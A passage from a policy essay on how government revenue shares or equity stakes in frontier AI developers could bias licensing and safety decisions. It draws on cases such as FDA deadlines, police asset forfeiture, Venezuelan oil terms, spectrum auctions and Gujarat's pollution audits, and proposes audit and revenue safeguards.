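Payment can also affect how quickly an authority decides. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies user fees and, in return, has had to meet deadlines. It had to act on 90 per cent of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). In 1997 Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs. Critics of the 1992 law had warned that it would make the FDA too dependent on the companies' money, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error* (2008).

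Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues examined the approval times of new drugs from 1950 to 2004. They found that, once the deadlines were in force, the FDA approved a disproportionate number of drugs in the last two months before a deadline. Those drugs were also more likely to have serious safety problems later, with 14 per cent doing so in the original results, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. The drugs with problems included the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, withdrawn in 2000 over liver damage (Relias Media's *News Briefs* lists others).

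The FDA disputed the study as soon as it appeared and prepared a rebuttal, according to the Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues*. Part of the dispute was over which drugs had received "black box" warnings, the most serious on a US drug label. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five, but replied that the FDA had also "missed a whole bunch". His revised analysis raised the rate for the comparison group from 3 to 5 per cent and still found more problems among drugs approved near the deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The first study therefore probably overstated the difference.

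Rushed decisions are a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the drugs. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and cause more problems regardless of the deadline. But if that were the explanation, drugs that missed the deadline should have done at least as badly, because the FDA took even longer to review them. Carpenter found fewer problems among those drugs too.

The fees rewarded the FDA for deciding quickly, which it could do by refusing a drug, whereas a share of sales would have rewarded approval. Congress introduced the fees and the deadline together, so the study cannot separate their effects. An AI authority whose budget depended on finishing reviews within 30 days might similarly approve some models before its testers had finished, even if it received none of the developers' revenue.

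### Police who keep what they seize

The opposite incentive exists in some American states, where the government makes money from enforcement. Under civil asset forfeiture, police can seize cash or property they suspect is connected to a crime, often without a conviction, and some states let police departments keep the proceeds.

In *To Serve and Collect* (2019), Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok used these differences between states, together with local budget deficits, to test whether a need for money changes policing. They found that deficits led to larger increases in arrests for drug offences, drunk driving and prostitution where officials could keep more of what they seized, but specifically in arrests of Black and Hispanic people. Seizures of property also rose. According to Mother Jones' *Is Your Local PD Strapped for Cash* (2018), arrests for murder, assault and burglary, which bring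 in little money, did not rise similarly.

This design is stronger than most others here because it compares places with similar budget problems but different rules about who keeps the money. The results suggest that paying for enforcement produces more of it, but the increase is mainly in profitable enforcement and is uneven across the population.

Other police work may suffer as a result. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You) found that police solve violent crimes at significantly lower rates in cities that rely more on fees for revenue. These cities may have other problems that make crimes harder to solve, although the result held under several statistical methods.

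An AI authority funded by fines might therefore not be a good safety regulator. It could fine a developer for a late report in an afternoon, while an investigation into whether a model can help someone attack a power grid might take months and end without a penalty. It might also prefer developers to keep making small mistakes. But it would at least have a reason to look for violations, while an authority funded by a share of sales has a reason to avoid finding any that would stop those sales.

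### A state that sells alcohol and limits it

Sweden seems to contradict the idea that a government will encourage whatever it profits from. Its state-owned alcohol monopoly, Systembolaget, controls all shop sales of drinks stronger than 3.5 per cent alcohol. It operates under a public health mandate and reports to a health ministry (Stockwell et al., 2018, *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly*). Norway and Finland have similar monopolies.

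Stockwell and colleagues estimated what would happen if Sweden let private shops sell alcohol instead, either in specialist liquor stores or in grocery stores. Their earlier edition, *The Public Health Benefits of Alcohol Regulation* (2017), estimated that drinking would rise by the equivalent of 108 beers per person per year with liquor stores and 169 with grocery stores, or roughly two to three a week. The researchers also expected more deaths, hospital admissions and crimes.

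Sweden has not tried either version, so these figures come from a model and depend on assumptions about how private shops would change prices, opening hours and the number of outlets. Stockwell and colleagues cite evidence that drinking and harm have increased in other places that dismantled their monopolies, which makes the direction of the estimate believable even if its size is uncertain.

The Systembolaget case is a weaker test of financial temptation than it appears, because a monopoly can sometimes earn more by selling less. If it sells 100 bottles at a profit of $2 each, it makes $200. If it raises the price by $1 and sells 80, it makes $240. By contrast, a government with a share of several competing developers' sales gains most when they sell as much as possible. But Systembolaget's health mandate probably also limits its sales, since a seller interested only in profit would have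 little reason to keep its shops closed on Sundays.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ in what brings in the money, who receives it and who gets hurt.

| Case | What brings in money | Who receives it | Who bears most of the harm | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore oil | Production and leases | The federal government | Rig workers and the Gulf coast | Looser |
| Tobacco settlement | Annual payments linked to sales | State budgets | Smokers | Looser, in one lawsuit |
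| Public power and water | Lower spending on compliance | The public owner | Neighbours and customers | Looser |
| Chinese coal | More dangerous, better-paid methods | Mines and colluding officials | Miners | Looser |
| US drug review | Decisions on time | The FDA | Patients | Faster |
| US policing | Seizures and fines | Police and local governments | People who are arrested | Stricter where it pays |
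| Swedish alcohol | Profit on sales | The state | Drinkers, and the state's health service | Stricter |

Most of the pattern can be explained by what the government is paid for. Oil royalties depended on production, and the regulator favoured it. Police who keep what they seize make more seizures, and an agency that needed to meet deadlines made a burst of decisions just before them. A percentage of a developer's sales is most like the oil royalties, because the state receives money only when the authority approves.

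Whether the regulator keeps the money seems to matter less. The FDA and the police used it in their own budgets, but MMS collected royalties for the government as a whole and still came under pressure, because politicians wanted the revenue. Sending an AI developer's payments to the Treasury may therefore not be enough to protect the licensing authority. The publicly owned plants suggest that political ties can cause leniency even when the regulator has no financial interest.

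Sweden differs from the oil case in two other ways. Systembolaget answers to officials responsible for health, while MMS had a legal duty to promote the industry it policed. The harm from alcohol is frequent and easy to see, and the Swedish state pays much of the cost through its hospitals, whereas a major oil spill might not happen during a regulator's entire career. This fits the calculation at the start, in which future losses could restrain the state when accidents were likely but not when they were rare and enormous.

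An authority with a revenue share may still turn down revenue, as the US did when it capped chip sales to China and refused to license Blackwell chips. But those decisions concerned a danger that national security officials had worried about for years. A frontier model may present many dangers at once, and the authority might neglect only some of them. It could be strict about fraud or harmful advice to children, which produce complaints every week, and still approve a model with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, because in most years the catastrophe would not happen and the authority would still be paid.

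## Payment demanded or offered for permission

An authority that wants revenue can approve models too readily, but it can also withhold a licence without any safety reason until the developer agrees to pay. A developer can also start the exchange by offering money or stock for a faster or more favourable decision. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the payment was demanded or offered.

### What permission is worth

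In the running example, a developer has sales of $100 billion and costs of $70 billion. If it has no other market, being refused permission would cost it $30 billion of profit, so it would pay any amount below that. Officials who care only about revenue would accept any payment above zero. If both sides bargain equally well, they will settle on $15 billion, or 15 per cent of sales.

This price does not depend on how dangerous the model is. If officials counted an expected public harm of $10 billion, they would want at least that much, and splitting the other $20 billion equally would bring the price to $20 billion. A harmless model would still cost its developer $15 billion. If the expected harm were $35 billion, the developer could not afford to cover it, and the officials should refuse permission.

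The theory of rent extraction comes from the legal scholar Fred McChesney. Earlier economists had explained how governments create profits for companies, for instance by helping them form cartels. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*, McChesney pointed out that groups also organise to avoid losses. A politician can therefore threaten a company with a tax or restriction and gain something by not imposing it. Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* sums this up as officials taking part of the wealth that they refrain from expropriating entirely. According to a review from the Independent Institute, McChesney meant his theory to supplement the older one, because the older one had treated politicians as passive brokers.

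In McChesney's account, officials act for their own benefit, whereas a revenue share goes to the Treasury. Officials may still gain indirectly, because they can spend more without raising taxes and have a deal to announce. Trump may also have a personal interest, since he holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, according to CBS News, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Export licences that increased Nvidia's profits would make his holding more valuable, but it would lose value, like every other shareholder's, if Nvidia gave the government new shares for nothing.

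The chip deals look partly like bargaining. Trump asked Nvidia for 20 per cent and settled for 15, and nobody suggested that the risk from the chips had fallen in between. The later rise to 25 per cent is harder to interpret, because the H200 is both more valuable to Nvidia and more useful to the Chinese military than the H20.

### When the state asks for more later

The price of permission can rise after the developer has invested. Suppose $40 billion of its $70 billion in costs goes on data centres and training. Once it has spent that, it needs only another $30 billion to make its $100 billion of sales, so a refusal would cost it $70 billion, up from $30 billion before it invested. The table shows how this changes the bargain.

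| Situation | What a refusal costs the developer | Payment if the two sides split it equally |
|---|---|---|
| Before investing, with no other market | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| Before investing, with a profit of $12 billion available elsewhere | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| After investing, with no other use for what it built | $70 billion | $35 billion |
| After investing, if it could recover $25 billion by moving or renting out its equipment | $45 billion | $22.5 billion |

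If the state demands $35 billion, the developer loses $5 billion on the whole project but still pays, because shutting down would lose it $40 billion. A developer that expected this demand would not build. The state therefore has a reason to promise a low rate before the developer builds, but is tempted to break that promise afterwards.

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on multinational companies. A country that wants a mine has to offer generous terms while the company can still go elsewhere. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, and the original terms look far too generous to the country.

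Venezuela's heavy-oil projects followed this course. In the 1990s foreign companies agreed to develop four of them in the Orinoco Belt, where the oil is thick and expensive to process. The government attracted the companies with a very low initial royalty and the ordinary rate of company tax. It raised the royalty in October 2004, when the plants were running and oil prices had climbed, then raised both the royalty and the tax over the next two years.

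| | Original terms | From October 2004 | By 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty, including a later extraction tax | 1 per cent | 16.67 per cent | 33.33 per cent |
| Income tax | 34 per cent | 34 per cent | 50 per cent |

Ignoring deductions for the original investment, the state's take on $100 of oil that cost $30 to produce would have risen from about $24 to $52. In 2007 the government also required the state oil company to hold at least 60 per cent of each project. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left and took their claims to arbitration, while Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP stayed as minority partners.

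The government had a case for higher rates. The 1 per cent royalty was a temporary concession, and a state that owns the oil can reasonably want more of the money when the price rises sharply. But the companies were far less able to resist an increase in 2004 than before they built the plants.

Nvidia faced a small version of the same problem in 2025, when the government restricted the H20 after the company had built up stocks of it. A company with large stocks of a product made for one market has little bargaining power when it is asked for 15 per cent of the revenue.

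### What a developer can move abroad

A frontier developer is more mobile than an oil company in some ways. It can copy its trained model, which is a set of files, to a data centre in another country, serve customers from there, and hold its next training run somewhere else. But it cannot move buildings, power stations or grid connections, and many employees would not want to go. It can move the chips only to a place with enough spare power, and may need export licences to do so.

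The home government can also stop a developer from copying its model's files abroad. If the United States treated copying a model to a foreign data centre as an export, the developer would need US permission to move the model and avoid US charges. A smaller country that only hosted a data centre would usually have less power over a foreign developer, because the developer would already have a copy of the model at home.

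A cloud company often owns the data centre, so the developer has less to lose by leaving. The developer may still have to pay for years of computing it has promised to buy. Its departure would also leave the cloud company with a stranded building, so the cloud company might lobby for the developer to accept the state's terms.

Moving abroad also achieves little if the licence covers sales to domestic customers, because a developer with every server in Norway would still need American permission to sell to American hospitals and banks.

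The need for new equipment limits how much a state can safely demand. A copper deposit can last for decades, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within several years. A government that raised its share sharply might collect well from the current generation of chips but never get the next one. Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in developing countries in 1987 and did not find the steady loss of company bargaining power that was common in natural resources. Frontier AI resembles manufacturing in its fast-changing technology and natural resources in its immovable power stations.

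### When the company offers to pay

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires regulation and that the rules operate mainly for its benefit. A company might offer a government votes, campaign money or, in this case, a share of its revenue or stock in return for a quicker review, lighter rules or protection from competitors.

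A 30-day delay would cost the developer in the example about $2.5 billion in profit if it lost all its sales for that period but also avoided the matching costs. It would therefore be willing to pay $1 billion to avoid the delay. Such a payment is harmless if the authority spends the money on more testers and does the same work faster, but a general payment to the Treasury adds no testers. The authority could then save time only by reviewing less or by moving the developer ahead of others.

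A government with a financial interest in a developer may also be more willing to rescue it. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* says that public shareholdings would arguably increase the incentive for a federal bailout. A developer that expected a bailout would have less to lose from a reckless investment.

Existing owners can recover the cost of giving the government stock if its involvement raises the company's value. When OpenAI was worth $852 billion, a gift of 5 per cent would have left the existing owners with $809 billion. They would have been back where they started if the company's value had then risen by 5.3 per cent, to about $897 billion. Such a rise is plausible. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought a US stake could reassure investors who were nervous about regulation, Hindustan Times reports.

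He also warned that other countries might demand stakes in return for market access. A company that offers stock to one government weakens its argument for refusing others. If ten governments in turn each received new shares amounting to 5 per cent of the company, the original owners would keep about 60 per cent.

Threats and favours can appear in the same conversation. The Intel board papers contain both the warning that the deal was not a negotiation and, according to Primack, advice to the board to consider the "benefits of having a friend in this administration". Intel was offered help, including with customers. Trump, however, says he suggested a 10 per cent stake and Intel's chief executive agreed. The full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed at Intel's request, so it is hard to tell whether fear or the hope of customers had more influence.

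The government can also approve a project and invest in the company that benefits. In October 2025 Trump approved a road to a remote part of Alaska where Trilogy Metals hopes to mine, and the Defense Department announced that it would pay $35.6 million for a tenth of the company. Here the government was the one paying, but as a shareholder it stood to gain from its own approval. CBS News reports that Democrats in Congress worry about a lack of safeguards to stop such stakes from influencing permits.

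### Who can afford a percentage

A revenue share can shut out small developers even though they pay less than large ones, because training a competitive model costs a great deal however few customers it has. If a developer must spend $6 billion on training, plus 50 cents for each dollar of sales to serve its customers, it breaks even at sales of $12 billion. A 15 per cent revenue share leaves it 35 cents of each dollar to cover the training, which raises the break-even point to about $17.1 billion. A newcomer with sales of $15 billion would therefore make a profit without the revenue share and a loss with it.

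The established firm might welcome the loss of a competitor, but the revenue share would cost it a lot of money. The table compares the revenue share with a rule, such as a long application process, that costs every developer a flat $2 billion.

| | No charge | 15 per cent revenue share | Flat cost of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales needed to break even | $12 billion | $17.1 billion | $16 billion |
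| Profit of a developer with sales of $100 billion | $44 billion | $29 billion | $42 billion |

The flat cost keeps out almost as many newcomers as the revenue share and costs the large developer much less. Under the revenue share, the large developer would have to increase its sales to about $143 billion to be better off than with no charge. A company that mainly wanted to exclude rivals would therefore do better to lobby for expensive paperwork than for a revenue share.

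This fits Stigler's theory. Coglianese, in *Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explains that firms much prefer rules that act as barriers to competitors, such as requiring official approval before a new airline can enter the market. Exempting existing firms from new requirements also raises a newcomer's relative costs. If an AI licence exempted models already on sale, established developers could keep earning from them while a newcomer waited for its first approval.

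Congress could protect small developers from the revenue share by exempting, say, the first $20 billion of sales, which would return the break-even point to $12 billion. A shareholding would not create the same barrier, because giving up 5 per cent of the stock does not reduce what the company earns on each sale. But a shareholding could still favour the companies involved in other ways. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, complained that OpenAI's proposal would give one company "a government stamp of approval", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

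### OpenAI's offer and the limits on its model

People have applied both readings to OpenAI's proposal to give the government 5 per cent of its stock. The timing looks suspicious. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the news came out six days after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval. Altman is understood to have discussed the stock with officials including Lutnick.

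But NOTUS, citing two anonymous sources, reported that Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with officials in the weeks before June 2026. Semafor separately reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that he had offered in 2025 to cede equity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Altman reportedly pitches a government stake to Trump |
| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes a proposal for a public wealth fund |
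| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary reviews of frontier models |
| 5 June | Trump says he will look into giving the public a stake in AI companies |
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign users |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Anthropic |
| 2 July | The Financial Times reports the 5 per cent proposal |
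| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

If the reports are right, the June request cannot have caused the original offer. The offer also did not get OpenAI an exemption, because the government restricted its model anyway. The sequence does not support the idea that officials held back GPT-5.6 until they received the stock, since they cleared the model in July and nobody had announced a deal by early December.

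Anthropic was reportedly not discussing equity with the government, yet it regained permission after 18 days by agreeing to security measures. OpenAI's public release came 13 days after its preview. The two cases are too different to measure how much an equity offer helps, but Anthropic's shows that a developer could get permission without one.

This sequence does not rule out that the government demanded payment for permission or that OpenAI offered it. Newspaper reports may not have appeared when the offers were made, and nobody has published what Altman and Lutnick said to each other in late June. OpenAI may also have first wanted to share the gains from AI and later found the offer useful for improving its relations with the government. According to Avcioglu (2026), the Financial Times linked the proposal to growing political pressure in Washington. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic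 told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favour.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted lighter rules at the same time. Altman spent the weeks before the NOTUS report urging Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for models, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. This is consistent with Stigler's account, but it is also an ordinary position for a technology executive, and Altman could have held it without offering anybody stock.

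OpenAI is unlikely to have offered five per cent of the company just to end a 13-day delay. That stake was worth about $43 billion, while even a company with $100 billion of annual sales would lose only $3.6 billion of sales in 13 days. OpenAI might pay that much for years of goodwill, particularly if its competitors had to give up the same percentage, as Altman proposed.

Another motive is public opinion. NOTUS cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), some industry leaders believed that sharing the wealth would improve the technology's image. Trump said that people would "like it better". Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, saw the talks as a sign that the companies feared regulation. He dismissed a small stake as "tip money" and wanted as much as 50 per cent.

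Officials may also have restricted the models simply because they were worried about them. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) describes an older "public interest" theory, in which governments regulate because the public wants them to correct harmful or unfair market practices. The stated concern about GPT-5.6 was that hostile states or mercenary groups could use it for cyberattacks, which would have been a reason for caution even if OpenAI had never mentioned stock.

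The present evidence does not prove that officials demanded payment for permission or that a developer offered it. A message from an official linking the release to the stock would change that, as would a pattern of slower reviews for developers that refused to contribute. Such a pattern would be hard to detect under the June process, because the government approved GPT-5.6's first customers case by case and its criteria were unclear (Kundu, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*).

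Timing is also weak evidence that Trump wanted a stake in Nvidia in return for a favour. He suggested taking one the day after the company reinstated Jensen Huang with officials' reassurance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. But he had been taking stakes in companies for more than a year, and his advisers said he had not yet raised this one with Nvidia.

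### Why governments auction airwaves

Governments already openly sell permission to use radio frequencies. They have to limit who gets it because two phone companies using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other. In the 1980s the FCC, the US communications regulator, chose many of the licence holders by lottery. One group won the mobile-phone licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. Since 1994 the FCC has auctioned licences, so that kind of money goes to the public instead.

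If three companies expect a frequency to earn them $10 billion, $8 billion and $5 billion, the bidding stops just above $8 billion and the first company wins. A competitor's offer sets the price, under rules everybody knew beforehand. The sale requires neither threats from officials nor friendship with them. The winner also holds the licence for a fixed number of years, which makes it harder for the government to demand more once the masts are up.

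Another advantage of an advance payment over a revenue share is that it does not reduce the future profit that safety spending protects, because the developer has already paid whether or not an accident follows. In the earlier example, a developer with enough cash would still spend $2.2 billion on safety, compared with $0.8 billion under a 15 per cent revenue share.

AI permissions are not naturally scarce, because two developers can sell models in the same city without interfering with each other. A government that wanted high bids would have to limit the number of licences, and the bidders would then be paying for freedom from competition. Sidak points out that profits created by government intervention raise costs for the people who buy the product. Customers would pay more for AI, and the licensed models might be no safer.

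An auction could also award the licence to the more dangerous company. Suppose two developers each expect $30 billion of future profit and compete for one licence. The first spends $2.2 billion on safety, the amount that maximises its own gain, and accepts a 6.7 per cent chance of an accident. The second spends $6.3 billion and reduces the chance to 0.9 per cent. After allowing for safety spending and the risk of an accident, the licence is worth $25.8 billion to the first and $23.4 billion to the second, so the first wins. If an accident would cost outsiders $200 billion, the expected public harm is $13.3 billion from the first developer and $1.7 billion from the second.

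Even the use of airwaves can create dangers that bids don't reflect. In an auction that ended in early 2021, phone companies bid about $81 billion for frequencies near those that aircraft use to measure their height above the ground. The FCC had left what it considered a sufficient gap between the two bands, but the aviation regulator warned that the signals could mislead pilots landing in bad weather. Verizon and AT&T, which had already paid, twice delayed their launch and then agreed to keep some transmitters near airports switched off while airlines replaced or modified their equipment.

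## Licence terms that tie the payment to safety

An ordinary revenue share takes the same percentage from a careful developer as from a careless one. A legislature could change this by lowering the rate for developers that pass a safety audit. It could also control who collects and spends the money, or use a different tool that puts a price on the harm itself.

### A lower rate for passing an audit

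Suppose a developer has sales of $100 billion, and its rate falls from 15 to 5 per cent if it passes an audit. Passing saves it $10 billion, so it will buy a $4 billion safety measure if it needs one to pass, and still come out $6 billion ahead. The lower rate also leaves it more future profit to protect, which in the earlier model was a reason to spend on safety.

However, the reward depends on a developer's sales rather than on how dangerous its model is. A developer with sales of $20 billion gains only $2 billion by passing, so it will not buy the same measure even if its model is just as dangerous. The larger developer would buy the measure even if it prevented almost no harm. A fixed rebate of, say, $5 billion would treat the two equally, but the smaller developer owes only $3 billion at the full rate, so the state would have to pay it the difference.

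The audit also has to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If the developer would pass 95 per cent of the time with the measure and 65 per cent of the time without it, the measure adds 30 percentage points to its chances. That increase is worth $3 billion, which is less than the $4 billion the measure costs, so the developer will skip the measure. The measure pays for itself only if it adds more than 40 points.

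A developer may also find a cheaper way to pass the audit, such as training the model to do well on the tests the developer expects, or submitting a version with stricter filters than the one it sells. If this costs $1 billion and is just as likely to pass, the developer gains $9 billion instead of $6 billion. It will prefer gaming the audit whenever that costs less than $4 billion, and the state will then have given up $10 billion for a model that is no safer.

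| Outcome | State receives | Developer pays, including safety or gaming costs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer buys the measure and passes | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| The developer games the audit and passes | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| The developer fails and keeps selling | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| The authority stops the sales | Nothing | Nothing, but it loses its profit |

The state does best in the third row, where the authority finds the developer unsafe and lets it operate anyway. Officials who wanted revenue could therefore fail developers over trivial faults and let those with serious faults keep operating.

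A minimum standard that no payment can waive would help, with the lower rate reserved for developers that exceed it. But officials would then be tempted to set the minimum low so that more developers could sell at 15 per cent.

Another solution is to offset one developer's discount with a surcharge on the other. Suppose two developers each have sales of $100 billion. Each pays 10 per cent if both pass or both fail, but if only one passes, it pays 5 per cent and the other pays 15. The state receives $20 billion in every case, so it gains nothing by failing anyone. Passing still saves each developer $5 billion, whatever the other does. But each developer now gains when the other fails, so one that discovers a better safety technique has a reason to keep it secret.

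### Who chooses the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that audits can go badly wrong and that better rules can help considerably. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

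For two years, the researchers changed the rules for some of the plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the reports, according to 3ie (2019), which supports evaluations of development programmes. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. They reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were over the limit, and the plants polluted less.

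A licensing authority could copy most of this by choosing the auditor itself, paying from a pool that all developers contribute to, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, it is hard to know which ones could safely be left out. Rechecks would also be harder for AI than for chimney smoke, because there is no comparable way to measure how dangerous a model is.

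California has adopted a weaker rule. Its SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to develop criteria for recognising independent AI auditors. An auditor may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The company can still choose its auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with independence standards (CIO Dive).

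What the auditor examines also matters. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so a pass in January may apply to a model that nobody is using by June. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its internal models and research practices. That would keep the audit relevant for longer and cover models the developer never sells. But it would make a single pass or fail harder to interpret, because a well-run company can still release a dangerous model.

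### Separating the collector from the inspectors

A legislature could also put different agencies in charge of the money and the safety decisions. The United States did this after the Deepwater Horizon spill, when the Interior Department replaced its offshore oil agency with separate agencies for leasing, safety and revenue collection.

That three-way split ended on 10 July 2026, when the Interior Secretary merged leasing and safety into a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. That is the separation most relevant to a revenue share, but the officials who lease the seabed and those who inspect the rigs now work for the same agency.

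According to the order, the spill was mainly due to operational failures by companies, the safety rules adopted since then remain in force, and having two bureaus required duplicate managers and computer systems. The order also states that the merger is expected to help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The split was meant to shield inspectors from that sort of pressure. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the old agency after the spill have warned that the merger could weaken oversight.

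The separate safety bureau had a mixed record. In 2016 the congressional audit office, GAO, found that the bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between warnings and fines (GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016)). The bureau carried out GAO's recommendations, though some took years. A GAO official said the bureau had made much progress since its formation, but credited its regional staff more than its leaders (Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*).

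None of this shows whether the separation itself prevented accidents. The government also tightened its safety rules after the spill, so even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to the separation.

Separation has costs too. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) compared US federal agencies and found that regulators with other duties perform worse, but that splitting an agency can be worse than leaving it whole if the two halves need to work closely together. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports that the old oil agency had trouble passing production data between its revenue staff in Colorado and its regulators, who were mostly near the Gulf of Mexico.

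An AI collector would have a similar problem because its sales records would show how widely customers use each model, which inspectors need to know. The law could require the collector to share usage figures but not the amounts owed, though inspectors could still estimate those amounts from public prices.

Norway separated the two functions more firmly. In 2004 it made the safety division of its petroleum directorate an independent agency under the labour ministry, while the directorate continued to manage oil resources under the petroleum ministry. The safety division had already been reporting to the labour ministry, according to Havtil's *Our history* (Havtil is the agency's current name), so the change was smaller than it sounds.

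Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, later examined the agency's work, mainly from 2013 to 2017. Its report, *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment*, found that the agency was generally good at following up incidents but that its supervision had limited impact on companies in the cases investigated. The agency had also let the Goliat oil platform start up before anyone had properly guaranteed that it was safe. The auditors wanted the agency to check more often that companies had fixed their faults and to use tougher penalties where necessary.

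The agency did not collect the oil money, so a conflict of interest within it cannot explain these failures. A more likely reason is that the Norwegian system leaves detailed decisions to companies and relies on "mutual trust and respect", in the words of the Norwegian government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*. Such trust can make it awkward to refuse consent for a finished platform, and the same might be true of a finished AI model.

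A separate safety agency also needs enough staff, because a government that wants more approvals can weaken an independent inspector by leaving it short of staff, without giving it any improper order. The administration requested $252.6 million for the US bureau in 2025, but Congress held its budget at $220.4 million (Congressional Research Service (2026)). The bureau's top safety regulator in Alaska later wrote that staff cuts had left the office there "below sustainable levels", even though a new law required more lease sales off the Alaskan coast (E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). The administration has since proposed cutting the staff of the leasing and safety bureaus by a combined 20 per cent, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*.

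### Where the money goes

The destination of a revenue share, which is $15 billion a year in the running example, affects who will lobby for approvals.

| Destination | Who loses if the authority suspends a model | How to reduce the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| General budget | The finance ministry, and politicians who have already planned to spend the money | Leave the receipts out of the budget until they arrive |
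| Equal payments to citizens | Every voter, by a small amount | Save the money in a fund and pay out only a small part each year |
| A particular programme, such as retraining | Its staff and the people it serves | Guarantee the programme's budget from other taxes |
| Testing and inspection, as a share of sales | The inspectors themselves | Fix the inspection budget in advance |

Money paid into the general budget benefits so many people, each so slightly, that few members of the public would notice a suspension. The pressure would come from inside government, where it is harder to see. A jobs programme like the one in Casar's bill would have fewer beneficiaries, but each would have more to lose and so more reason to call a member of Congress.

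A suspension would reduce citizens' next payment much less if their fund saved the money instead of paying it all out each year. If the government shared out the $15 billion among 340 million Americans each year, each person would receive about $44, and a three-month suspension would cost them $11. If the money instead went into a fund that paid out 5 per cent of its value a year, the same suspension would reduce each person's next payment by about 55 cents. Alaska's fund works in a similar way, which should make residents less sensitive to one bad year for oil.

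A fund that saves would make tiny payments at first. Five per cent of the first $15 billion is $2.20 a person, and a politician who had promised Americans a share in AI might not want to wait decades for larger payments. The fund should also avoid investing heavily in AI developers, because a suspension would then reduce the value of its savings as well.

Spending the licence revenue on oversight has the clearest link to safety. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on AI could give regulators a steady income, which they need because governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI experts. But if regulators received a fixed percentage of sales, suspending a model would cut their budget.

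A fixed budget would keep the inspectors' income from depending on how many models they approve. Congress could guarantee them $500 million a year for five years and use other taxes to make up the difference if the revenue share raised less. That amount is more than twice the US offshore safety bureau's budget but only a thirtieth of the hypothetical revenue share, so most of the money would still have to go elsewhere. If AI companies grew quickly, the budget could also be far too small by the end of the five years.

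### Safeguards in the law

A rate published in the statute would stop officials from haggling over the price of a licence, as Trump did with Nvidia. The conditions for any discount should be published too, or officials will haggle over discounts instead. The authority could not quickly raise a statutory rate for a model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected, but that may be acceptable if it can still suspend the licence.

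The law could also require the authority to publish its safety decision, with reasons, before any official discusses payment with the developer. An approval should take effect on the day of the decision. Otherwise officials could approve a model and then withhold the licence until the developer agreed to pay, as may have happened with the H20. Officials would still know that an approval will bring in money, but they could not use the approval as a bargaining chip when negotiating the payment.

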